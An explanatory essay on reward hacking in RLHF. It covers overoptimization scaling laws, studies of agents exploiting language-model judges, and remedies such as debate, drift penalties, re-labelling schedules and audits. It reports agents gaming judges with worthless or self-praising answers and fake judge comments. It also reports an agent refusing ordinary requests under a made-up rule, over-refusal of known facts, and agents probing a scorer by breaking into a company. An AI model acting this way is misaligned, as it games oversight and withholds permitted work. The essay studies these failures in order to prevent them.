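Suppose an agent writes 100 answers and submits the one with the highest score. The true quality of its answers follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the true quality plus an error, and the errors follow the same curve, independently of quality. The two variances add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean:

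predicted quality of the winner = 2.51 · 1.41 ≈ 3.5

Half of the variance in the scores comes from quality and half from error, so on average only half of the winner's lead is real:

true quality of the winner = 3.5 · 1 / (1 + 1) ≈ 1.8

A judge without errors would have picked an answer worth 2.5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that, in general, the share of the lead in score that reflects true quality equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of the scores. If errors of this kind were the only ones, more selection would always improve true quality, though by less and less.

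Quality falls only with a different kind of error. The last column below shows the same judge with one flaw added. It gives a score of 10 to one answer in a thousand, chosen at random, regardless of quality.

| Candidates | Predicted quality | True quality | True quality with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

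If a flaw in the judge inflates the score of one answer in 1,000, the chance that at least one candidate triggers it is about 10% with 100 candidates and 63% with 1,000, and it is nearly certain with 10,000. The winner is then an answer of average quality with a score inflated by the flaw.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version. They call errors heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large one shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors have much heavier tails than true quality, answers with extremely high scores are on average no better than ordinary ones. They examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, so rare huge errors may not be the usual problem. But their guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they doubt that real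 errors are.

Exploiting random errors in a judge can only bring answer quality back to average. Quality falls further if the judge tends to give bad answers high scores. For example, a reward model trained on examples in which the longer answer was usually better might keep raising its score for length well after extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues report seeing agents write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

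### Measuring overoptimization

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI use the term *overoptimization* for training against a learned score so hard that true quality suffers. To measure it, they needed to score a very large number of answers, and human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to fit smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against a small reward model, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n candidates, and used the gold model's scores as the measure of true quality.

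They measured how far the agent had moved from its starting point by the *KL divergence*, which is 0 if every answer is as probable as before and grows as the probabilities change. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score R followed two simple curves:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score from picking the best of n peaks at 1 when d = 2, or about 150 candidates, and falls to 0.66 with 60,000 candidates. The small reward model's own score keeps rising, so a designer who watched only that score would see steady progress. The researchers chose the formula for best of n using up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

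Larger reward models had a smaller β, so answer quality peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, and models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

Newer work has found similar patterns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fitted a revised law that explained 97–99% of the variation. Methods that skip the reward model and train the agent directly on comparisons have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also describes these methods' results well.

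### Language-model judges as the reward

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school maths problems. A frozen judge read each problem and solution, without the correct answer, and the reward depended on how probable it made the solution's being right. These are the results for an agent with half a billion parameters and three judges from the same family, Qwen2.5, after 150 training steps:

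| Judge's parameters | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Wang also trained this agent with a reward for correct answers only, and its accuracy ended at 32%. The training was evidently too short to teach it much with any reward, so the largest judge doesn't explain the lack of progress, although the small judges did harm the agent's performance.

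In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge, and fitted smaller judges to its scores. Training with judges that gave a score without reasoning first always led to severe reward hacking, though larger judges delayed it. The agents' scores from the judge that trained them became nearly perfect, while their scores from the gold judge kept falling.

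An agent could still exploit judges that reasoned before scoring. The gold judge's scores rose as well, so the problem seemed solved until the researchers read the answers. One agent had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite a rule it had made up and add a favourable review of its own refusal. The gold judge still gave high scores after the researchers tried several times to warn it in its instructions. On a public creative-writing test with a different judge, GPT-4.1, this agent beat the comparison model about 90% of the time.

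This is a serious problem for any experiment that uses a model as the gold standard, including Gao and colleagues'. A rising gold score can mean that the agent has improved or that it has found an error the gold judge shares. The usual check before training, measuring agreement with the gold judge, wouldn't have helped much either, because the best reasoning judge scored 89 out of 100 and the largest judge without reasoning scored 88.

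### Which error the agent finds first

An agent can learn to exploit an error only if it sometimes produces an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges mark as correct, such as a lone punctuation mark, and defined the *exposure* of each kind:

exposure = answers per step · how often the agent gives it · how often the judge accepts it

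Suppose the agent writes 256 answers per training step. If 4% of them are worthless in one way and the judge accepts half of those, the agent gets about 5 undeserved rewards per step. If 0.5% are worthless in another way and the judge accepts 90% of those, the agent gets about 1. The agent should learn to produce the first kind sooner, even though the judge is worse at spotting the second.

In the main experiment, agents exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 they first exploited the kind of worthless answer with the highest exposure. Ranking the kinds by the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first one correctly in 6 runs. Lyu and colleagues had fine-tuned the agent on worthless answers because it almost never wrote any by itself (19 in 174,760). The study is therefore good evidence about which error an agent will exploit first, but it doesn't show how often agents exploit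 errors without this fine-tuning.

A designer can do this audit before training and block the most exposed kind of error with a simple rule. In four runs where the researchers blocked one kind, the agent exploited another. The audit had correctly identified the second kind in three of those runs. Blocking one kind at a time therefore takes several rounds.

Exploitation also happened only on hard problems. The training program, like many current ones, compares eight answers to the same problem and measures each reward relative to the group's average and spread. A rewarded answer has a relative value of 2.5 if it is the only one rewarded, but 0.5 if six are. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that the judge accepts is often the only one rewarded, so it has a large effect on the agent. Leaving out hard problems would remove this effect, but those are the problems the agent most needs to practise.

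### Confident wrong answers

Most of the wrong answers in Wang's study looked like ordinary solutions. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the agent correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. When an agent exploits this kind of judging error, the acceptance rate rises during training while accuracy stays flat or falls. A designer can see this only if some problems have known answers.

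A better judge is harder to exploit. Wang measured the rise in the judge's acceptance of wrong answers as a share of the largest possible rise. For the smaller agent, this share was 98% with the smallest Qwen2.5 judge, 82% with the middle one and 37% with the largest. But the designers of the most capable agents may have no better judge available.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a remedy for that case at Google DeepMind. The agent solved competition-style maths problems and soon became better at them than its judge. When trained with the judge alone, it learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words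 to 500.

In the debate version, a second copy of the agent criticizes each solution before the judge decides, and gains whatever the first copy loses. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for an agent that learned from the correct answers. This recovers 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain of two percentage points was small. The larger benefit of debate was that accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas with the judge alone it rose and then fell. This stability is valuable when nobody knows the correct answers, because nobody can then tell when to stop training. However, debate was slower to train, and mathematics is a favourable subject for it because a critic can point to a definite error.

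### Length, order and style

Without a word limit, the critics in the debate experiment exploited the judge by writing longer and longer criticisms, and they won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Penalizing critics for exceeding a limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also kept them from explaining subtle mistakes properly.

Limits like this are crude, but subtler corrections don't always work. In the 2024 study of direct alignment, adding a length correction to the training objective didn't relieve overoptimization and might have made it worse.

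An agent easily carries a learned preference for length over to new questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) built a grader that rewarded long answers, and in all 8 runs the agent also wrote long answers to new questions. But longer answers can also be better. With one of the paper's real judges, an agent doubled the length of its answers and correctly answered a third of the questions it used to get wrong. A designer who sees answers getting longer therefore still has to check whether they are improving.

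A judge that compares two answers may favour the first, but an agent can't exploit this if the program shuffles the answers, because the agent can't choose its position. The preference then only adds noise. Asking twice, with the answers swapped, and averaging the results removes a constant preference. If the judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 60%. Comparisons have other weaknesses, though. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one, the agent exploited the judge faster.

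For style, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the damage by adding known biases to a judge. Each agent got the ordinary score plus a bonus whenever its answer had a certain feature. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the agents scored as follows:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
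| None | 42.8 |
| Ordinary score only | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a certain tone | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The bonus for self-praise left the agent worse than it had been before training. Removing the bonus gained 11.3 points. The researchers knew about this bias because they had added it themselves, but in practice a designer has to discover the bias first. One way is to count suspicious features among the highest-scoring answers and watch for a sudden rise, which is part of how Wang and colleagues determined when the hacking began.

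Agents most easily pick up features that are common in good answers. In a second set of runs, on instruction following, hacking began at about step 116 with favoured words, which were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and at about step 478 with self-praise, which was more common in bad answers. A harmless-looking habit that accompanies real improvement early in training may therefore be a warning sign.

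An agent can come to exploit a judge's errors without reinforcement learning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that changed only an agent's instructions. The judge favored explanations that used certain terms, and the program rewrote the instructions so that the agent used those terms in every explanation. The designers had tuned the judge on 15 examples, where it agreed with people 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, it agreed with them 51.9% of the time.

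### Judges that resemble the agent

A judge may also favour answers like those it would have written. If the agent and the judge are the same model, all the agent's candidate answers get roughly the same bonus at first, so this preference has little effect on their ranking. The preference matters more as training moves the agent's style towards the judge's.

Wang's results don't support choosing a judge from another developer as a general remedy. With a Qwen2.5 agent and judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 37% of the maximum possible increase with a Qwen2.5 judge, 67% with a Llama judge and 85% with an OLMo judge. Before training, the Qwen2.5 judge was also the best at telling right answers from wrong ones, which seems to have mattered more than whether the judge and agent came from the same model family.

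A second judge is still useful for spotting exploitation. Yue and Vance found that, on training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from agents it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the agents had mostly memorized which wrong answer worked for which question.

Agents may also investigate how a judge works. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. To search the records, METR relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s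 bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist calls this AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. Without a comparison with an unrelated model, we can't tell whether the model was credulous because it resembled the agents it was analyzing.

### Shared blind spots

Yue and Vance found that a strict judge can reject correct answers. Their agents answered short factual questions and got 1 point if the judge accepted the answer, 0 if it didn't and half a point for "I don't know". With a lenient judge, the agents learned to guess, so Yue and Vance raised the threshold, which is the probability of being correct that the judge required to accept an answer. At the strictest setting, the threshold was about 0.98, and one judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic even though it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

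The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that the agent had answered correctly. The judge rejected 11 of those answers. On new questions after training, the agent refused 98% of those about former states whose capitals it had known, but still answered almost all those about present-day states. With the words "I don't know" blocked, it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

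To check the cause, they copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those 12. When the judge rejected none of the 12, the agent refused 31% of the questions about former capitals. It refused 85% when the judge rejected four and 97% when the judge rejected all 12. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the problem, so a designer would have to break the results down by type of question to find it.

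A vote among five judges didn't help. It rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 answers, and the agents lost 85–95% of the category. Showing the judge the correct answer eliminated the loss, but someone who already has the correct answers has little need for a judge.

A remedy that needed no correct answers worked almost as well. For each question, the researchers sampled 32 answers from the untrained agent, then rewarded the agent for giving the most common one, or for abstaining where the samples disagreed. The trained agent refused only about a tenth of the former-capital questions and did about as well overall as agents trained on the correct answers. But because this reward is based on the agent's own answers, it also reinforces any wrong answer that most of the samples share. A judge that learned the same misconception from similar text would accept that answer too.

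### Ensembles and penalties on drift

The arithmetic of the 100 candidates explains why the five-judge vote failed. If five judges have independent errors, averaging their scores cuts the variance of the error from 1 to 0.2 and raises the winner's true quality from 1.77 to 2.29. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.84, and true quality rises only to 1.85. An ensemble is therefore worth using only if its judges make different mistakes. Yue and Vance's judges often made the same ones. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

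Another common countermeasure is to penalize drift, which means subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the score:

training objective = score − λ · KL divergence

A penalty for moving away from its starting point makes the agent give up some score to stay where the judge is more reliable. Results have been mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early. It kept the agent closer to its starting point but didn't improve the true quality reached at a given distance. Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent hacking of their non-reasoning judges. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it did prevent excessive hacking of a small maths judge. That paper's own method, which penalizes large gradients during training, led to better final performance, but according to the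 paper it could also cause hacking with some reward functions.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that some exploits are further from normal behaviour than others. The agent in the gradient paper filled its answers with stray brackets and tags, which a model normally almost never writes, so the drift penalty for them is high. A fluent wrong answer or a short refusal is much closer to normal. Yue and Vance used a drift penalty throughout, and their agents still gave up the former capitals.

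Very large errors are another weak point. If an agent raises the frequency of the flawed answer in the first table from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, its KL divergence is only about 0.014, and its average score rises by 0.09. If the judge gave that answer 1,000 points instead of 10, the average would rise by 9 for the same divergence. This is why Kwa and colleagues find that a penalty on drift can't guarantee good results when errors are heavy-tailed. They suggest limiting the range of the score, which would cap the gain.

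### Errors a live trainer makes too

People also reward flattery, and they can mistake apparent success for real success. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human comparisons to position itself so that it only seemed to grasp a ball. A reward model that copied those people perfectly would make the same error. Fitting the model more closely to human judgments can't remove this kind of error, although a different camera angle might.

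Other errors arise only when a model replaces the person. One of Lyu and colleagues' judges accepted a lone punctuation mark as the answer to 63% of maths problems, which no attentive person would do. A frozen judge also keeps making the same mistake however often the agent exploits it, whereas a person might be fooled once or twice and then notice the repetition.

Replacing a trainer with a learned judge can make exploitation worse even if the judge is no less accurate, because the judge gives many more ratings. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, agents collected between 234 and 804 undeserved rewards from a flaw before exploitation took hold. A Deep TAMER trainer gave roughly 720 to 1,000 ratings in a whole session, so an error made once in a thousand ratings would probably occur at most once. A judge with the same error rate would make it about 77 times in the 76,800 answers of one of Lyu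 and colleagues' main runs.

### Exploits in one step and in several

Myopic training, as in MONA, prevents exploits that require the agent to give up reward at one step to gain more later. In the invented example about writing tests, weak tests lowered the agent's reward by 0.2 at the first step and raised it by 0.5 at the second. Ordinary training reinforced the weak tests because the total was positive, but MONA didn't, because it trains each step only on that step's reward.

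If the agent wrote the tests and the code as a single answer, it would get the net gain of 0.3 at once, and both methods would reinforce the exploit. In the experiments with language-model judges, the worthless answers, fluent mistakes and self-praise also each took only a single answer. In nearly all of those experiments, an answer was one action with nothing after it, so myopic training would have made no difference.

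Asking an agent for visible steps doesn't by itself make each step a separate action. When Kenton and colleagues had the agent write its solutions in numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly. The judge still gave one score to the whole solution, so the agent could be rewarded for steps that misled the judge only in combination.

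## Deciding when to ask people again

A frozen predictor can fail even if the agent never exploits it. Suppose a trainer teaches an agent a driving game for fifteen minutes and leaves. The car mostly crashed, so nearly all the ratings concern staying on the road. After another hour of training, the agent drives well enough to reach traffic, but nobody has rated an overtaking move. The predictor still scores overtaking by extrapolating from ratings of driving on an empty road. If good and bad overtaking get about the same score, the agent stops improving. Someone then has to rate the agent again, and the designer has to decide when to ask for ratings and which behavior to ask about.

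### Why early ratings go stale

Collecting more ratings before the trainer leaves doesn't solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the original agent's outputs can misdirect later training even with unlimited labels. In practice, a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, so its best fit depends on which outputs the labels cover.

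For example, suppose an answer gains a point of quality for each sentence up to the tenth and loses a point for each one after that, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. For answers of two to eight sentences, the best line rises by one point per sentence and fits perfectly, so more labels on short answers wouldn't change it. But for answers of twelve to eighteen sentences, the best line falls by one point per sentence.

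Ackermann and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to the old comparisons that resemble what the agent does now:

weight = (current probability of both answers) / (original probability of both answers)

If the current agent is 20 times as likely as the original agent was to write one answer and 10 times as likely to write the other, the comparison counts 200 times as much. The method needs no new labels, and it beat standard training on a summarization task and a chatbot task. But it can only give more weight to existing comparisons, and if the original agent wrote a certain kind of answer once in a million, 100,000 compared pairs probably contain none. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also reports faster training when the reward model continually adapts to the current agent's responses. If nobody has given an opinion about overtaking, neither method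 can supply one.

In one version of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training and fitted the reward model to those alone. The agents did poorly. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long volleys that kept repeating the same sequence.

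The likely reason is that an untrained agent misses nearly every ball, so the early clips show many lost points and hardly any won ones. A script with access to the true score made these comparisons, and there were about as many as in the normal version. Human error and a shortage of labels therefore can't explain the failure, and the remaining explanation is the timing of the comparisons.

### Four ways to ask

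Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that a key to making the method practical is that the person needn't always be present and the agent doesn't wait for their feedback. That leaves at least four ways to use the person's time. The table assumes that the agent writes 76,800 answers, as in one of Lyu and colleagues' main runs, and that each human judgment takes half a minute.

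| When or what to ask | What it catches | What it misses | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a fixed rate, say one answer in 100 | Common errors, all through training | Rare errors and sudden changes between questions | 6.4 hours |
| Where several predictors disagree | Cases that the existing labels don't settle | Errors that all the predictors share | 6.4 hours for the same number of questions |
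| In rounds, about the current agent's behaviour | Behaviour that has appeared since the last round | Changes within a round | 8.3 hours per round of 1,000 |
| By auditing 100 random judgments | A high overall error rate | Rare errors and mistakes the auditor also makes | 50 minutes per audit |

Asking at a constant rate is simple, but an agent usually changes fastest at the beginning, so Christiano and colleagues asked less often as training went on. In Atari, they collected 500 comparisons from an untrained agent, then asked at a rate roughly proportional to 5 / (T + 5), where T is the number of frames played so far, in millions. By the end of a 50-million-frame run, they were asking at one eleventh of the initial rate. About three quarters of the comparisons after the first 500 came in the first half of the run. They also fitted the reward model to only the latest 3,000 labels, so that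 labels on new behaviour had more influence. Asking less often over time suits an agent that improves steadily, but it leaves few questions for one that discovers something new near the end.

### Asking where predictors disagree

To get more from each question, Christiano and colleagues fitted three predictors to different random samples of the same comparisons. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and asked people about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues call this variation a crude measure of uncertainty, and in some tasks choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

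A pair can be uncertain without being worth a question. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend covering varied examples and comparing pairs whose scores differ moderately. A simple case shows why. If two answers differ by x on some feature, and the model gives that feature a weight of 1, the information a comparison provides about the weight is

information = p(1 − p) · x²

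where p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first answer. At x = 0.1 the answers are nearly identical and the information is 0.0025. At x = 8 the result is a foregone conclusion and the information is 0.02. At x = 2.4 it is 0.44.

Differences between predictors' scores can also overstate their disagreement. If one predictor gives two replies 1 and 2 points and another gives them 6 and 7, both still rate the second reply one point higher. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures uncertainty on pairs of replies. It also separates pairs on which people would be split from pairs unlike the training data, since only the second kind is likely to benefit from a better judge.

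Even a perfect measure of disagreement can't find an error that all the predictors share. Write each prediction as

prediction = true score + shared error + own error

The true score and the shared error are the same for every predictor, so the spread between predictions depends only on the errors the predictors don't share. Suppose three predictors estimate the chance that people prefer a reply with an invented source at 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, when nine in ten people would prefer the other reply. For a second pair of replies, they estimate 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The program sends the second pair to people because those predictions vary more, even though the predictors are badly wrong about the first pair.

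Predictors fitted to the same comparisons have the same gaps in their training data, so we should expect them to share errors. Judges from different sources can share errors too. Yue and Vance's five judges, for example, rejected nearly all the same correct capitals. Agreement between predictors is therefore poor evidence that they are right, though disagreement is still a good way to choose which cases people should label.

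### Asking about the current agent

The most direct way to deal with stale ratings is to ask people about what the agent does now. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the cycle four times. In each round, the latest agent gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, a labeller compared the answers, and the researchers refitted the reward model and trained the agent again. The labeller was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for people.

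The labeller scored first-round agents negatively once they had drifted far enough from their starting point. Fourth-round agents kept positive scores at the same distance, provided each round restarted from the original agent. Keeping the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because this gave the reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. But a reward model fitted to only the newest 1,000 also clearly beat the first-round model, which had the same number. So both the number of labels and the agent they describe matter.

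Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Restarting the agent each round also mattered. When training continued from the previous round's agent, the average score from the labeller didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, so a better reward model couldn't repair the agent. With people as labellers, four rounds would take about 33 hours at half a minute per comparison.

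Wolf and colleagues' advice to keep old labels seems to conflict with Christiano and colleagues' decision to drop them. The restarts may explain this, because a restarted agent goes through its early behaviour again, which makes the old labels relevant again. The simulated labeller also had a fixed standard. If people rate an action relative to the agent's current habits, their old labels may no longer match the ratings they would give today.

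Refreshing the model can also backfire. In the straight-line example, a model refitted only to answers of twelve to eighteen sentences would predict a quality of 19 for a one-sentence answer, whose true quality is 1. The agent would then switch from long answers to very short ones.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study a related problem, in which the agent's flawed outputs become the data for the next reward model and reinforce the errors it is exploiting. In their experiments with small networks, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people want. They trace it to training that treats the reward model as fixed. In their simplest setting, where each label is a numerical score, an agent that anticipated the next refit would maximize

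effective reward = predicted score + c · (true score − predicted score)

where c measures how far one more label on this output would move the model's average prediction. With c = 0.5, an output with a predicted score of 10 and a true score of 2 is worth only 6. Gauthier and colleagues add an approximation of the missing term to training, and report that it prevents the collapse in small environments and in a language model with a billion parameters.

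I̶t̶ I have a reservation about this remedy.

It gives the agent a reason to consider how its outputs will change its judge, which is the kind of incentive MONA removes. The correction also depends on the new labels being right. If people like the flawed output too, the formula uses their mistaken score as the "true score".

### Dividing the labels

Several recent methods let a language model do most of the labelling and leave the rest to people. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model first labels every pair of replies, and a reward model learns from those labels. The program then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support the label. People correct labels near the bottom of the ranking, where support is weak. At the very bottom, where the scores strongly favour the other reply, the program reverses the label without asking anyone. After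 several rounds, the labels were about as accurate as fully human ones but took only 6–7% of the human work. For 100,000 pairs at half a minute each, that would be 50 to 58 hours instead of 833.

Consistent errors are again the weak point. If the language model always prefers confident replies, the reward model learns to prefer them too, and those pairs land at the top of the ranking. *RLTHF* has people check a sample from the top, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to detect a major mismatch.

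In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose which comparisons people should label, rather than assuming it should be the uncertain ones. They collected both human and language-model labels for 10,000 comparisons, and the model predicted which mixture would produce the best reward model. The chosen mixtures beat either source alone by 7–13% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and by 2–3% when the reward models picked the best of several answers. Prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns benefited most from human labels.

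A designer can also send doubtful cases to a stronger model. Xu, Lu and colleagues found that doing this during training worked better than sending the same number of pairs at random. On the hard part of one benchmark, a leading reward model chose correctly 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 78.9%. Using a stronger model saves human time, but no one checks whether its judgments are right.

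### What an audit can promise

An audit estimates the judge's overall error rate. A person picks judgments at random, decides each case without seeing the judge's verdict, and then counts the judge's serious errors.

Suppose 100 random judgments contain none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

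(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

The judge's serious-error rate may be much lower, but the audit can't rule out 3%. Over 76,800 answers, that would be about 2,300 serious errors, far more than the agents in Lyu and colleagues' main runs needed to start exploiting a flaw. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 clean judgments, or two and a half hours of work, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995, or 25 hours. These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every serious error. If they notice only 80%, the bound from 100 judgments rises to about 3.7%.

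The bound applies only to the answers the agent was giving at the time of the audit. Suppose the judge accepts every answer with an invented source, and the agent writes such an answer 0.5% of the time. An audit of 100 judgments has a 61% chance of including none of these answers. They earn full reward, so further training may make them more common. If they reach 40% of the agent's answers, the judge is wrong at least 40% of the time, even though the judge hasn't changed.

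More sophisticated guarantees have the same limitation. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two uncertainty thresholds to route each item to a fast language model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert. It cut labelling costs by 78.51% while keeping the error rate under a chosen limit with high probability. The guarantee holds for any data distribution, but the items used to set the thresholds have to represent later items, which keep changing as an agent trains.

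### Rejecting harmful updates without asking anyone

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, propose a method, MCVL, that needs no further human ratings. It checks surprising experiences before the agent learns from them:

1. The agent acts and receives a reward. If its reward model predicted roughly that reward, the program stores the experience as usual.
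2. Otherwise, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It simulates how both copies would behave and scores them with the current reward model, plus an estimate of the reward after the simulation ends.
4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other.

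In one test, the agent should push a box upward, but a faulty cell pays 5 points, and the most profitable way to trigger it moves the box down. The reward model learned from a version without the faulty cell, so it gives a low score to the copy that has started seeking the 5 points, and the program discards the experience.

If the score is never off by more than ε, MCVL rejects every experience that would lower the agent's true return by more than 2ε. The factor is 2 because the two copies' scores can be wrong in opposite directions. For example, with ε = 3 and true returns of 20 and 12, the better copy scores at least 17 and the worse one at most 15.

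In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, MCVL's agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the faults. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long in the robot tasks. The check made a difference in only two of the seven tasks, because a frozen reward model without it was enough in the other five.

MCVL depends on clean starting data. For the grid worlds, the researchers built versions without the exploit, which requires knowing what the exploit is. In the robot tasks, random behaviour was enough because it rarely triggered the fault. Without such data, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner in the box task. It also can't reject an exploit that its reward model already scores highly. For instance, an agent in a boat race may circle to collect boosts if the model has learned to score boosts highly.

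For the driving agent, MCVL could stop a broken sensor from corrupting what the trainer taught, but it couldn't distinguish good overtaking from bad, because its reward model would have the same gap as the frozen predictor.

### Handing over and back

None of these studies tests a complete handover, but together they suggest a reasonable procedure:

1. Before the trainer leaves, fit the predictor to the earlier part of the session and test it on the last part. If it can't predict the trainer's most recent ratings, keep the trainer.
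2. Save the agent and the predictor. Decide how long the agent may train alone, and how many serious errors will bring the trainer back.
3. Let the predictor take over for that period. Meanwhile, send people some cases where predictors disagree and some that the program picks at random.
4. At the end of the period, audit a fresh random sample of the current agent's behaviour. Leave out the disagreement cases, because they would distort the error rate.
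5. If the audit passes, save the agent again and start another period. The old bound has lapsed, so the next period needs its own audit.
6. If it fails, stop training and bring the trainer back. Return to the last saved agent that passed, or to the original if the problem began earlier.
7. Have the trainer rate the behaviour that caused the failure, along with ordinary current behaviour. Refit the predictor to the old and new ratings, test it on new ratings that it hasn't learned from, and make the next period shorter.
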